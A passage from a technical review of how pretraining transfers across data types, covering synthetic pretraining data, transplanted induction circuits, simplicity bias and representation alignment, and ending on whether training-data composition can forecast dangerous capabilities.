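| MP-Struct Core | +0.9 | +0.6 | −0.044 |
| Removing repeats | −7.2 | −2.3 | +0.587 |

Shuffle Dyck improved retrieval in all 12 comparisons across sizes and mixtures, and in seven of them the improvement exceeded the variation between checkpoints. On the grammar test, the improvement exceeded that variation in only one comparison. This is evidence against Hu and colleagues' view that brackets help by preparing the network for grammar. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports a larger effect on retrieval, with training on brackets raising accuracy at finding an item in a long context from 10% to 98%.

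However, better retrieval does not reliably predict better general scores. In models with 3 billion weights, training on brackets lowered the retrieval loss by 0.030 and raised the general score by 1.8 points with the SmolLM3 text mixture. With the OLMo3 mixture, it lowered the retrieval loss by 0.056 but did not change the general score. Both changes in retrieval loss were small compared with the variation between checkpoints.

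The comparison of tasks also depends heavily on the poor result for removing repeats. A lack of practice at retrieval would explain why that task doesn't help, but not why it causes a loss of seven points. Wu and colleagues even found that removing repeats was the best of their simple copying tasks, though they did no language training in between. Copying a string such as 123123 also requires retrieval from an exact position, but Hu and colleagues found that it did not help with language.

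Hu and colleagues explain the copying result by proposing that the data must also be learnable. In theory, a transformer can learn Shuffle Dyck in a way that works for longer strings than it has seen, but copying does not fit the same class of easily learned programs. Difficulty may matter for automata too. Veitsman and colleagues found that automata with 16 states gave a lasting advantage, while noisier ones with 256 states gave only an early one. Lee and colleagues report that simpler automata work better when the model trains on code next, and more complex ones when it trains on mathematics or web text.

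These findings suggest that the data should contain links between distant tokens and a rule that the network can learn. Stern and colleagues found no consistent ranking of brackets, automata and code across training budgets, so researchers can't yet choose the best dataset in advance. The amount of language training that follows and the quality of the starting weights are better guides to whether pre-pretraining will help.

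## What inside the network carries over?

Better starting weights removed some of the gains from pretraining on brackets and automata. Trockman and Kolter (2026), in *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs*, divide the benefit of pretraining into stored knowledge and a good initialization, meaning a set of weights from which training goes faster. When the pretraining data and the new task's data share no facts, the stored knowledge would have to be a reusable computation, such as finding an earlier copy of the current token.

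These explanations make different predictions. If the network reuses a computation from pretraining, the benefit should come from particular weights and should shrink once a network without pretraining has learned the same computation. If the pretrained weights are merely easier to train from, random weights of the right size should work about as well, and the choice of which attention heads to copy should matter little.

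### An induction circuit, step by step

The induction circuit, which completes repeated patterns, is the best-understood candidate for a reusable computation. Given "a b c a b", it predicts "c" because "c" followed the previous "b".

The circuit needs attention heads in two different layers. At every position, a previous-token head attends to the position before and adds that token's identity to the vector:

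| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | a | b | c | a | b |
| Added by the previous-token head | – | a | b | c | a |

An induction head in a later layer then compares the current token with these additions. At position 5 the current token, b, matches the addition at position 3, so the head attends to that position and copies its token, c, to the output. This procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens mean, so the same heads could complete "7 2 9 7 2" or a repeated phrase in Turkish.

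A previous-token head has to attend by position alone, whatever the tokens are. It can do so if an earlier layer adds the same constant vector at every position and the head reads only that vector. Many newer transformers use rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key by an angle proportional to the position. With a constant query and key, the attention score then depends only on the distance $\Delta$ between two positions:

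$$\ell(\Delta)=\sum_p A_p\cos(\theta_p\Delta-\varphi_p).$$

Here $A_p$ is the strength of pair $p$, $\theta_p$ is its rotation per position, and the weights determine the phase $\varphi_p$. If $\varphi_p=\theta_p$, every term is largest at distance 1. For a pair with $A=1$ and $\theta=1$, the scores at distances 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0.54, 1, 0.54 and −0.42. That pair peaks again near distance 7, but pairs that rotate at other speeds do not, so the sum favours the previous token.

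### Moving the circuit between networks

Fittschen and colleagues tested whether this circuit explains why earlier training on text helps a network learn English. They trained "donor" networks with 127 million weights on English, German or Turkish text, on Shuffle Dyck brackets, or on English with every word replaced by its part of speech, such as noun or verb. They then trained the donors on new English text and compared them with networks that started from random weights.

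The researchers discarded the embeddings and output layer between the two training stages and trained a new tokenizer, so any benefit had to come from the body of the network, even when both texts were English. They tuned learning rates for the randomly initialised networks but not for the pretrained ones, so any bias favours the baseline.

After 10 million words of English, the best English, German and Turkish donors had lowered perplexity by 45%, 35% and 37%. Most of the benefit therefore cannot be knowledge of English. The best part-of-speech donor lowered perplexity by 20%. (Text donors that had seen only a million words did harm, raising perplexity by 24% to 51% after 10 or 30 million words of English. The team has no explanation for this.)

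To find induction heads, the researchers gave each network 128 random tokens followed by the same 128 tokens again. A head's score is the average share of attention that goes from each repeated token to the token just after its first occurrence. Heads in untrained networks score about 0.006, and the researchers counted heads scoring above 0.3 as induction heads.

In a run of 100 million words, the English donor's advantage peaked at about 30%, while only the donor-started network had induction heads. The advantage narrowed between 15 and 30 million words, as the randomly initialized network formed its own. Three induction heads also appeared in the same places in all three runs from the same English donor. Three runs from one set of random weights formed 12 induction heads in total, and no two runs had one in the same place.

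The stronger evidence comes from Fittschen and colleagues, who copied parts of the English donor into an otherwise random network. They also did the reverse, giving those parts of the donor new random weights and keeping the rest. The circuit heads in the table are two previous-token heads and four induction heads, and the "other heads" are six chosen at random from the same layers. The figures are percentages of the donor's full gain, after 30 million words of English.

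| Parts | Gain when copied into a random network | Gain left after randomizing them in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| First block and six circuit heads | 79 | 6 |
| First block and six other heads | 37 | 28 |
| First block alone | 14 | 30 |
| Six circuit heads alone | 15 | 59 |
| Six other heads alone | −12 | 97 |

Copying the first block and the circuit heads, which together make up 7.7% of the network's weights, recovered most of the gain. The circuit heads added 65 points to what the first block achieved alone, and the other heads added 23.

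Randomizing the circuit heads removed 41% of the gain, while randomizing six other heads removed 3% (last two rows). This comparison is fairer than the drop to 6%, which overstates how much depends on the circuit heads because randomizing the first block alone already left only 30%.

The heads depend on the first block because its feedforward layer supplies the constant vector. When the team replaced that layer's output with its average, one of the previous-token heads still scored 1.00 and one of the induction heads scored 0.80. When they set the output to zero, both scores fell to 0.03.

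Copied weights could contain hidden knowledge of language. To rule this out, the team wrote the circuit into a random network by hand, without copying any weights. They placed the heads where the donor had them and used a few measurements from the donor, such as how much the weights in its first feedforward layer lined up. After 30 million words, the network with the hand-built circuit had a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for a random start.

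The hand-written weights were the usual size for a random network, so better scaling cannot explain the result. The induction heads also worked before any training, with scores of 0.74 to 0.81. This is strong evidence that the network reused a computation, although it covers only one design, one network size and one training length.

### Why the head start faded

A network trained on enough English forms induction heads even without a donor, and a donor helps little after that. After 100 million words, perplexity was 45.3 for the best-trained English donor and 46.6 for the random network. A comparison after 10 million words therefore mostly measures how early a network forms induction heads.

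The brackets must help through something other than induction heads. The Shuffle Dyck donor had none, and the network that started from it formed them no earlier than the randomly initialized network did. Its lead over the random network peaked at about 15% after 4 or 5 million words, before any of the networks had induction heads, and then stayed near 5% up to 100 million words. Fittschen and colleagues do not determine the cause.

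Stern and colleagues doubt that what a network learns in a first phase of training, on automata, brackets or code, survives a second phase on web text. They gave some networks the same vocabulary in both phases, so that they could keep measuring the loss on the first phase's data during the second. That loss began to rise as soon as the second phase started. For brackets and automata, the networks may only have learned to assign low probability to tokens that no longer appeared. But most of the tokens in code also occur in ordinary text, and the loss on code rose too, which Stern and colleagues take as a sign that the networks were overwriting what they had learned.

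Both findings can be true, because a network can get worse at predicting code while keeping a small circuit that helps with both code and prose. Loss on the first kind of data measures the whole skill, so it doesn't reliably show whether one part of it survived. Testing the heads directly, as Fittschen and colleagues did, is more informative.

### Attention or feedforward layers?

Other researchers have transferred all the layers of a given type. This method is less precise, but they have applied it to more kinds of data. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, trained tiny transformers, with two layers and vectors of 16 numbers, on simple generated tasks. They then kept either the whole network, only its attention layers or only its feedforward layers, reset any other weights, and trained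 all the weights on a new task.

One of the new tasks was retrieval, which meant finding the value stored with a given key among 30 pairs. A network with random starting weights scored 11.3%. The table shows average percent accuracy over ten seeds.

| First task | Whole network kept | Attention only | Feedforward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a string | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 |
| Adding and removing items from a stack | 55.2 | 98.9 | 7.1 |
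| Removing repeats | 18.9 | 88.9 | 8.3 |
| Nested brackets of four types | 98.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 |

Training on copying had given the attention layers nearly everything that retrieval needs, but the feedforward layers prevented the network from using it. An experiment that kept only the whole network would have found almost no transfer. Most transfer experiments keep the whole network, so their negative results call for caution.

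The pattern was the opposite for brackets, where moving either type of layer alone gave no benefit. The two types may have to work together, or the benefit may depend on the learned position vectors, which the team reset whenever they moved only one type of layer.

The team also combined the attention layers of a network trained to remove repeats with the feedforward layers of one trained on a cellular automaton. The combination averaged 89% across retrieval, sorting and two kinds of addition, compared with 81% for the same attention layers alone and 57% for a random start. Individual runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 23 points between random starts on one kind of addition.

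Pretraining might help simply by making attention more selective. Much the same group tested this in *Procedural Pretraining*. They measured each head's selectivity by its entropy,

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of attention given to token $i$. A head that attends to a single token has an entropy of zero. Keeping only the three most selective heads preserved the benefit on the new task, and keeping the three least selective gave roughly the score of a random start. The team then trained a network without pretraining and added a penalty that pushed three of its heads toward the same low entropy. Retrieval remained far worse, so it matters which tokens the heads attend to as well as how selective they are. One weakness is that the team picked out the selective heads after training on the new task, which may favour heads that this training had already put to use.

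In larger networks, the most useful layers to keep depended on the target data. *Procedural Pretraining* reports that keeping only the attention layers worked best for Java code without comments, while keeping only the feedforward layers worked best for Wikipedia articles and web text. Keeping both was best for commented code and mathematics problems. A network that kept only the feedforward layers needed 42% of the usual web text to match one with no first phase, compared with 55% for a network that kept the whole body.

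Lee and colleagues found nearly the opposite for web text. After training networks on automata, they reset different groups of layers to random weights. Resetting attention hurt results most on both web text and code. Keeping the feedforward and layer-normalization weights worsened results on web text but hardly affected those on code.

The difference may come from the first-phase data. The tasks in *Procedural Pretraining* use short strings, while each automaton sequence is at least a thousand tokens long and has its own rule to infer. The automaton data therefore seems likely to demand more of attention. No experiment has compared the two kinds of data on this point in the same network.

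Researchers usually credit feedforward layers with storing facts, so it is also puzzling that these layers help with language after training on data that contains no facts. The constant vector that Fittschen and colleagues traced suggests that they may help by supporting attention, which doesn't require storing anything about the world. This is only a guess, because their network used rotary position embeddings and the GPT-2 design in *Procedural Pretraining* does not.

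Training on automata may also produce induction heads. Lee and colleagues found 22 times as many induction-like heads in networks trained on automata as in untrained ones. They counted a head if it scored higher than 99% of heads in untrained networks. About 1% of untrained heads pass by definition, so roughly a fifth of the trained heads did. But because untrained heads score close to zero, a head could pass with a score well below the 0.3 that Fittschen and colleagues required. The count also does not show that these heads caused the gain in language, which researchers could test by copying them into a random network.

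### Are the weights just better scaled?

The alternative explanation is that pretraining leaves weights of a more useful size. Lu and colleagues tested this by replacing the pretrained weights in their frozen GPT-2 with random weights that had matching statistics. The table gives test accuracy in percent, and the last column gives the share of the gap between random and pretrained weights that the matched weights closed. The table omits Bit XOR because every network solved it.

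| Task | Random | Matched statistics | Pretrained on text | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 75.8 | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| MNIST | 91.7 | 97.2 | 98.0 | 87% |
| ListOps | 34.3 | 37.4 | 38.4 | 76% |
| Remote homology | 9.3 | 11.0 | 12.7 | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | 61.7 | 56.5 | 68.2 | None |
| Sequential CIFAR-10 | 36.1 | 33.1 | 38.6 | None |

The size of the weights can matter this much because an attention score is the product of a query and a key. If the entries of the query and key matrices become five times larger, the scores become 25 times larger. Softmax turns scores of 0.1 and 0 into shares of 0.52 and 0.48, but scores of 2.5 and 0 into 0.92 and 0.08. A head with small random weights therefore averages over almost everything it receives, while one with larger weights can pick out a single item. Bit memory requires picking out one string from five, so this may be why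 matched weights were enough.

That result also changes how to interpret the attention patterns in the frozen GPT-2. On bit memory, its first layer attended to the stored string most similar to the partly hidden one. This resembles a lookup learned from text and reused, but the task does not require one, because random weights of the right size also solved it. On XOR, GPT-2 attended to the two bits it had to compare, and a random network showed the same pattern more weakly.

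On both versions of CIFAR-10, the matched weights did worse than ordinary random weights. Weight size therefore explains least on sequential CIFAR-10, where text pretraining helped the frozen networks most after Rothermel and colleagues tuned the learning rates. Tuning might also change the matched weights' scores.

Shinnick and colleagues ran a similar test by shuffling the weights within each layer, which keeps every value but destroys the arrangement. Retrieval and addition lost most of their benefit, while sorting and next-word prediction on children's stories kept more of theirs. Part of the language gain therefore seems to come from weight size even in these experiments, though that gain was small, from 40.2% to at most 41.6%.

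We learn more from these tests when the altered weights succeed than when they fail. If random weights with the same mean and spread as the pretrained weights perform as well, the learned structure was unnecessary. If they perform worse, better-chosen random weights might still have matched the pretrained ones, because the mean and spread describe very little of a matrix. Wu and colleagues make this point about their own results.

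On web text, Lee and colleagues measured a perplexity of 17.83 when starting from random weights, 17.77 from random weights with the statistics of the automata-trained network, and 16.32 from the trained network itself. Matching the statistics produced only 4% of the improvement, which is evidence against automata helping by changing the size of the weights. But in a similar experiment, Stern and colleagues eliminated the advantage by starting with smaller word embeddings. Lee and colleagues did not transfer the embeddings, so their control probably left these at the original size.

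### Writing the structure in by hand

Mimetic initialization copies more than the size of pretrained weights. Researchers look for a pattern in those weights, express it as a formula, and impose it on random weights without any pretraining. In the version that Lee and colleagues tested, the product of the query and key matrices is

$$W_QW_K^{\top}\approx\alpha Z+\beta I,$$

where $Z$ is a random matrix, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the experimenter chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The attention score between two vectors $x$ and $y$ then contains the term $\beta\,x\cdot y$, which is large when the vectors are similar. Each position therefore tends to attend to itself and to positions like it. A second formula subtracts a multiple of the identity from the product of the value and output matrices.

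*Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* (2023) reports gains of up to 5% for vision transformers on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 and up to 4% on ImageNet, with smaller gains in language modelling. These networks were not pretrained on other data, so the gains come only from better initial weights.

*Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) compares the method with pretraining in Mamba, a network that updates a fixed-size memory as it reads a sequence. A pretrained Mamba with 130 million weights learned to copy strings of 50 characters and to recall stored items. A Mamba with hand-set structure and no pretraining did nearly as well, especially on shorter strings. The pretrained layers that worked best as a starting point for copying also tended to have this structure. Much of pretraining's benefit for copying therefore came from a structure simple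 enough to set by hand.

The mimetic formula barely helped in language modelling. Lee and colleagues tried several values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the best lowered perplexity only from 17.83 to 17.81. The hand-built induction circuit, by contrast, matched a donor trained on 100 million words. The two experiments differ in network size and amount of text, but the formula's design is probably also a reason. It shapes each attention layer separately, while an induction circuit needs heads in different layers to work together. The circuit also needs a feedforward layer, which earlier mimetic methods left alone and Trockman and Kolter have now added.

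The hand-built circuit fits both of the original explanations because it is a working computation and also a better set of starting weights. The experiments instead separate the effect of the weights' size, which was enough for bit memory, from the effect of their arrangement, which was decisive for the early gains in English.

### From text to control

The evidence for the induction circuit comes from transfer between languages, where names and phrases recur in both kinds of text. It does not show what helps a model control a simulated walker. Fittschen and colleagues note that their circuit explains how a model completes short, exact repeats, but not approximate ones. A walker's joint angles and speeds almost never repeat exactly.

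Two results from the control experiments are also evidence against induction as the explanation. Induction heads don't help a network predict independent random tokens, yet pretraining on such tokens prepared a small Decision Transformer at least as well as pretraining on Wikipedia did. And when Takagi moved single blocks of GPT-2 into a random network, almost any block sped up learning, even though an induction circuit spans two layers and can't fit in one block.

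These gains more likely come from weights that are easier to train from, but an experimenter could test this directly by giving one Decision Transformer a hand-built induction circuit and another random weights that match GPT-2's statistics, then training both on the same recordings. If only the circuit produced a gain, that would be evidence that control can reuse a computation learned from text.

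## Why would unlike kinds of data share anything worth learning?

An induction circuit is useful wherever sequences repeat, but that does not explain why text, photographs and proteins should share learnable patterns. Researchers have given three main explanations. One is that most data comes from fairly simple processes, so a network biased toward simple patterns does well on many kinds of data. Another is that text and images describe the same world. The third is that language stores abstractions people have built up over generations.

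These explanations lead to different predictions. If simplicity matters, meaningless but orderly data should prepare a model well for almost any task. If the shared world matters, the pretraining data has to be about that world. If language is special, text should work better than other data, especially on tasks that involve human concepts.

### Simple patterns and the ideal predictor

The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that outputs it in some fixed programming language. A million digits that alternate between 1 and 0 have low complexity, because a very short program prints them. A list of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the list itself.

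In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) use this idea to answer an old objection to general-purpose learning. If every way of sorting examples into two classes is equally likely, every learner averages 50% accuracy on examples it has not seen. But nearly all of those labellings have no pattern. Fewer than 1 in 500,000 can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the labelling itself. Labels in real datasets compress by far more than 20 bits, so the objection does not rule out a learner that works well on many kinds of real data.

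Ray Solomonoff described an ideal learner of this kind in 1964. It averages the predictions of every possible source, meaning every program that generates data, possibly with the help of random bits. The probability it gives to a sequence $x$ is

$$\xi(x)=\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x),$$

where $\nu(x)$ is the probability that source $\nu$ produces $x$. The weight $w_\nu$ is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, scaled up so that the weights add up to one, and $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for that source.

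Suppose the data really comes from source $\mu$. No term in the sum is negative, so the sum is at least as large as the term for $\mu$:

$$\xi(x)\ge 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x).$$

Taking $-\log_2$ of both sides turns the probabilities into losses in bits:

$$-\log_2\xi(x)\le-\log_2\mu(x)+K(\mu).$$

The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of a predictor given the true source by at most $K(\mu)$ bits, however long the sequence is. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) states the bound in this form. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that if the total error over an endless sequence is finite, the errors must shrink to zero, so the predictions converge to those of the true source.

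A mixture of four programs shows how this works. Suppose the true source alternates between 1 and 0, and the data so far is 1010.

| Program | Length in bits | Weight | Probability of 1010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a fair coin | 1 | 1/2 | 1/16 |
| Always print 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Always print 0 | 3 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Alternate, starting with 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1 |

The mixture gives 1010 a probability of 1/2 × 1/16 + 1/8 × 1 = 0.156, a loss of 2.68 bits. It gives the four digits in turn probabilities of 0.63, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.83, so by the fourth it already assigns a fairly high probability to the digit that continues the pattern. After ten digits its loss is 2.99 bits, compared with 10 for the coin alone, and it stays below 3 bits, the length of the alternating program, however long the pattern continues.

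The bound holds for photographs as well as text, because it requires only that some program could have generated the data. It is weak for short sequences from complicated sources. If a source takes a million bits to describe, the mixture may incur up to a million extra bits of loss before it predicts as well as the source does. No computer can calculate the full mixture, so its relevance to transfer depends on whether real networks resemble it.

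### Do real networks prefer simple sequences?

Goldblum and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on number sequences generated by short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 as i counts up from zero. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of its shortest formula, and found that the probability GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell exponentially as its complexity rose. Larger versions of GPT-3 had a stronger bias towards simple sequences.

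This could partly be familiarity, since simple number sequences are also common on the web. The team's test of GPT-2 with random weights rules that out. They had it generate strings of ten binary symbols and measured each string's complexity as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. The untrained network also produced simple strings exponentially more often than complex ones, though pretrained GPT-2 had a stronger preference for them.

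A preference that a network has before training cannot have been learned from text. It helps explain why one design works on many kinds of data, and perhaps why frozen random transformers did so well on images, but only the preference that pretraining adds could contribute to transfer.

### Pretraining on random computation

If simple computational patterns are common to most data, a network should be able to learn them from programs chosen at random. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) tested this with data from LSTMs with random weights. Each LSTM turned random characters into a partly predictable sequence, and Bloem often passed the output through further random LSTMs. In theory, each further pass covers at least as wide a range of sources, but the mixture may also lose more bits.

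Bloem trained transformers on about 20 million of these sequences and tested them on real files without further training. The transformers predicted English Wikipedia, a German book and program code better than a Markov model that was fitted to the same context and predicts each character from up to five before it. Larger transformers did better on the real files.

On most of the artificial test data, however, the transformers did not beat the Markov model. They failed to solve a task in which six random bits are followed by the same bits in reverse. Bloem accepts that "universal" is a slight overstatement, since an ideal universal predictor would easily solve such a task.

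Bloem also fine-tuned one of the models on Wikipedia or the source code of Linux. It reached about the same loss as a randomly initialised model, but roughly a million training examples sooner, not counting the 20 million artificial examples. With a higher learning rate, the two models reached exactly the same loss, so the benefit was mainly speed.

*Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that searches for useful programs instead of choosing them at random. One transformer, the generator, writes short programs, and a second, the learner, predicts their output. The generator is rewarded when training on a program's output would move the learner's weights in the direction they have recently been moving. This favours patterns that build on what the learner has already learned, and gives little reward for pure noise.

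Neither network trained on natural data, although the team used prediction errors on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. With more computation, the learner became steadily better at predicting text, images, speech and music.

Training on programs drawn at random, with shorter ones more likely, improved predictions much more slowly. In a sample of 164 million such programs, the team found arithmetic sequences but no geometric or Fibonacci sequences, both of which the generator had produced by round 512 of training. The choice of training programs therefore mattered a great deal, and a preference for short ones was not enough in practice. Data from random grammars worked better than data from self-play for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech.

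Cowsik and colleagues distinguish universal structure, such as copying and recursion, from contingent information, such as the facts and symbols of a particular dataset. Computation alone can supply universal structure, but contingent information has to come from the world. They found that error fell with computation at about the rate reported for training on natural data, and cautiously suggest that universal structure also accounts for much of what networks gain from more natural data. Similar rates are only indirect evidence for this, and all the networks had fewer than 25 million weights.

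### From the ideal predictor to a trained transformer

Ordinary training lowers a network's average loss. If each training sequence comes from a source drawn at random according to the weights $w_\nu$, the predictor with the lowest possible average loss is Solomonoff's mixture. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, asked what happens when a network only comes close to that loss.

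They add up the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities over a whole sequence. For the ideal mixture, this total is at most about $K(\mu)$. If the network's average training loss is $\eta$ bits above the minimum, the bound becomes

$$O\!\left(K(\mu)+\eta\,2^{K(\mu)}\right).$$

With $\eta=0.001$ and a source of complexity 20, the second term is about 1,049, compared with 20 for the first, leaving out constants. The second term is so large because a network can predict a rare source badly while barely raising its average loss. Li and Teng prove that such large errors are possible for infinitely many sources. But the weighted average of the extra error across sources is only of order $\eta$.

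A training set made almost entirely of prose contains few raw pixel values, so a low loss on the whole set guarantees little about photographs. This weakens the argument most where transfer would be most surprising. Developers also don't sample their data according to Solomonoff's weights, and a transformer can do only a limited amount of computation for each token. The bound concerns a predictor that adapts as it reads, so it applies more naturally to Chinchilla's compression of images than to Decision Transformers, whose weights changed during fine-tuning.

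Kolmogorov complexity also does not account for how hard a pattern is to find. A short program can generate numbers that look random to any practical learner. By contrast, the Game of Life, a cellular automaton with very simple rules, produces shapes that move and collide in regular ways, which a learner can learn about even if it cannot simulate every cell. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes measuring how much structure a learner with limited computation can extract from data. It calls this epiplexity and estimates it roughly by the area between the training loss curve and the final loss.

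A network trained on data with high epiplexity stores more structure in its weights, including circuits it might reuse on other tasks. Finzi and colleagues say this helps explain why text pretraining transfers more broadly than image pretraining. They also stress that high epiplexity does not guarantee transfer, because it measures how much structure the network learned, not whether a new task needs that structure.

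### Text and images as views of one world

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on the same statistical model of reality. A photograph of a running dog and the sentence "a dog is running" can record the same event. If dogs are often near leashes, the two will tend to appear together in both pictures and sentences. Huh and colleagues prove that, in an idealised world where every event has exactly one picture and one description, certain learners would learn the same similarities between events from either kind of data.

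"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why the representations in different networks might converge: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, and networks prefer simple solutions. The third reason overlaps with the simplicity explanation, so evidence of convergence alone would not be enough to tell the two explanations apart.

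To measure alignment, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, they found the ten other images that a vision model represented as most similar to it, and the ten other captions that a language model represented as most similar to its caption. The alignment score is the average share of these neighbours that match. For example, if we used three neighbours instead of ten, and the vision model picked items 2, 5 and 9 while the language model picked 5, 9 and 14, the item would score 2/3. Better language models aligned more closely with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, compared with about 0.01 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 is strong or weak alignment.

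Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether larger models look more alike by chance. Longer vectors raise some similarity scores even between unrelated networks, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to pick the best match from. The team shuffled the pairing of images and captions, recomputed the scores, and used the results as a new zero point. The correlation between language ability and a global measure of similarity, which compares all the pairwise relations, then fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation between language ability and a measure based on shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The team concludes that networks become more alike in which items they place close together, but not in the overall arrangement.

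The agreement on neighbours is also quite coarse. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, which gives every item much closer neighbours. The alignment score between vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of vision models or pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. For a picture of a car, a vision model might find cars in the same pose, while a language model might find captions about the same make. Alignment stayed stable when the team counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead of the nearest ten items. Recent language models did not continue the upward trend when ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

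Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree partly because some use stricter measures of agreement than others. Matching ten nearest neighbours among millions is a much finer test than matching ten among a thousand, so some of the drop in agreement is an effect of scale. They also found that correcting for the choice of the best match over all layers can itself remove the global trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, the trend kept its direction, so they consider global convergence an open question. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what networks are converging to.

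All these results are compatible with text and image models grouping things into the same broad categories, such as animals and vehicles. This shared grouping could make it easier to connect a language model to an image encoder. But measures of alignment compare two trained networks, and do not show that the weights of one are a good starting point for training the other.

### Is language special?

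Lupyan and colleagues argue that people use language for more than reporting what they already know. They cite people who lack number words and struggle with exact quantities, even in a culture that uses numbers. Deaf children who do not learn a conventional sign language have difficulty with spatial reasoning and with understanding other minds. People also learn new categories more easily when the categories have names. If words help people form abstractions, predicting text might help a network form them too.

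The strongest reply comes from neuroscience. Fedorenko and colleagues found that sentences activate a network of brain areas that tasks involving numbers, actions or other people's thoughts do not. They conclude that language is a tool for communication and that thought is independent of it. Lupyan and colleagues answer that skills can become separate with practice, so language may have helped develop the other skills even if they are separate in the adult brain. Adults who lose language after a stroke usually still understand other minds, which fits this answer. But deaf children without a sign language also miss much conversation and teaching, so their difficulties in understanding other minds may come partly from a lack of information rather than a lack of words to think with.

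None of this settles what language does for an artificial network. Even if people need words to reason, language pretraining could improve a network's performance on pixels or joint angles for another reason.

### Which findings separate the explanations?

Pretraining on independent random tokens improves control, and this is the hardest result for all three explanations to account for. Such tokens describe no world, contain no human abstractions and have almost no structure to extract.

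Training on brackets and automata produced early gains in language learning. These gains favour shared computational patterns over shared facts as the explanation for transfer, although better starting weights removed some of them. A simulated household robot also did just as well on new combinations of goals when random words replaced its instructions. This result supports the same explanation, because one based on human abstractions would predict a loss.

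The shared-world explanation fits the results on images better. Text about objects, colours and positions improved answers to questions about pictures, which is hard to explain without shared content. Huh and colleagues also infer that images should help to train language models, but in joint training, captioned images made a network slightly worse at language.

Repeated letters helped image generation more than real web text did, which counts against reading that asymmetry as a sign that language is a special source of abstractions. Lupyan and colleagues propose comparing language-trained networks with nonlinguistic ones, which would be a fairer test if the two kinds of data had similar epiplexity.

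## Can dangerous capabilities be predicted from the composition of training data?

A developer knows the composition of a training set, meaning the share of each source and subject, before training begins. If those shares determined how good a model would be at breaking into computers or designing toxins, an inspector could use them to judge the danger in advance.

Suppose the data covers $k$ subjects with shares $h_1,\dots,h_k$ that add up to one, and the developer plans a network with $N$ weights and $D$ tokens of training. A forecast of the score on a hazardous task is then some function

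$$\hat S=f(h_1,\dots,h_k,N,D),$$

fitted on smaller or earlier models and applied to a new one. How accurate it has to be depends on the use. A developer looking for the best mixture only needs the forecasts to rank mixtures correctly. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to build needs the level, because a model forecast to complete 30% of attacks might complete 70%.

### A law for transfer from English to Python

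Hernandez and colleagues fitted a formula to their experiments with Python. It gives the effective data transferred, $D_T$, the amount of extra Python that pretraining is worth:

$$D_T=k\,D_F^{\alpha}N^{\beta}.$$

Here $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning, and $N$ is the number of model parameters, excluding embeddings. The composition of the pretraining data enters the formula only through the constants.

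| Pretraining data | $k$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in other languages | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a network pretrained on text, doubling its size multiplies $D_T$ by $2^{0.38}$, or about 1.3, while doubling the amount of Python data multiplies it by only 1.13. Doubling $D_T$ through size alone requires a network about six times as large.

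For a network with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives 142 million characters, about 470 times the Python used in fine-tuning. Doubling the number of weights raises the result to 185 million. In Hernandez and colleagues' worked example, for the original network and the same amount of Python, the ratio is about a thousand, so the formula can be off by a factor of two even within the range of the experiments.

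Replacing half the text with code in other languages raises the 142 million to 546 million. An increase is unsurprising, but the team had overestimated its size. Before the experiments, they would have guessed that this change helped a network with a few examples of Python by a factor of more than ten, whereas the fitted constants give a factor of about seven for 300 characters of Python. Nobody has a way to calculate $k$ or $\alpha$ from the shares of subjects in the training data, so the law summarises transfer that someone has already measured.

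The formula also fails when there is no fine-tuning data, which is the case a safety forecast most needs it to cover. If $D_F$ is zero, $D_T$ is zero too, although a pretrained model can plainly write some Python. The team worked around this by setting $D_F$ to one character, and estimated that a text model of GPT-3's size would start out as if it had trained on 370 million characters of Python. They call this estimate speculative. The formula fits only when Python data is scarce, and Python was the only target they tested.

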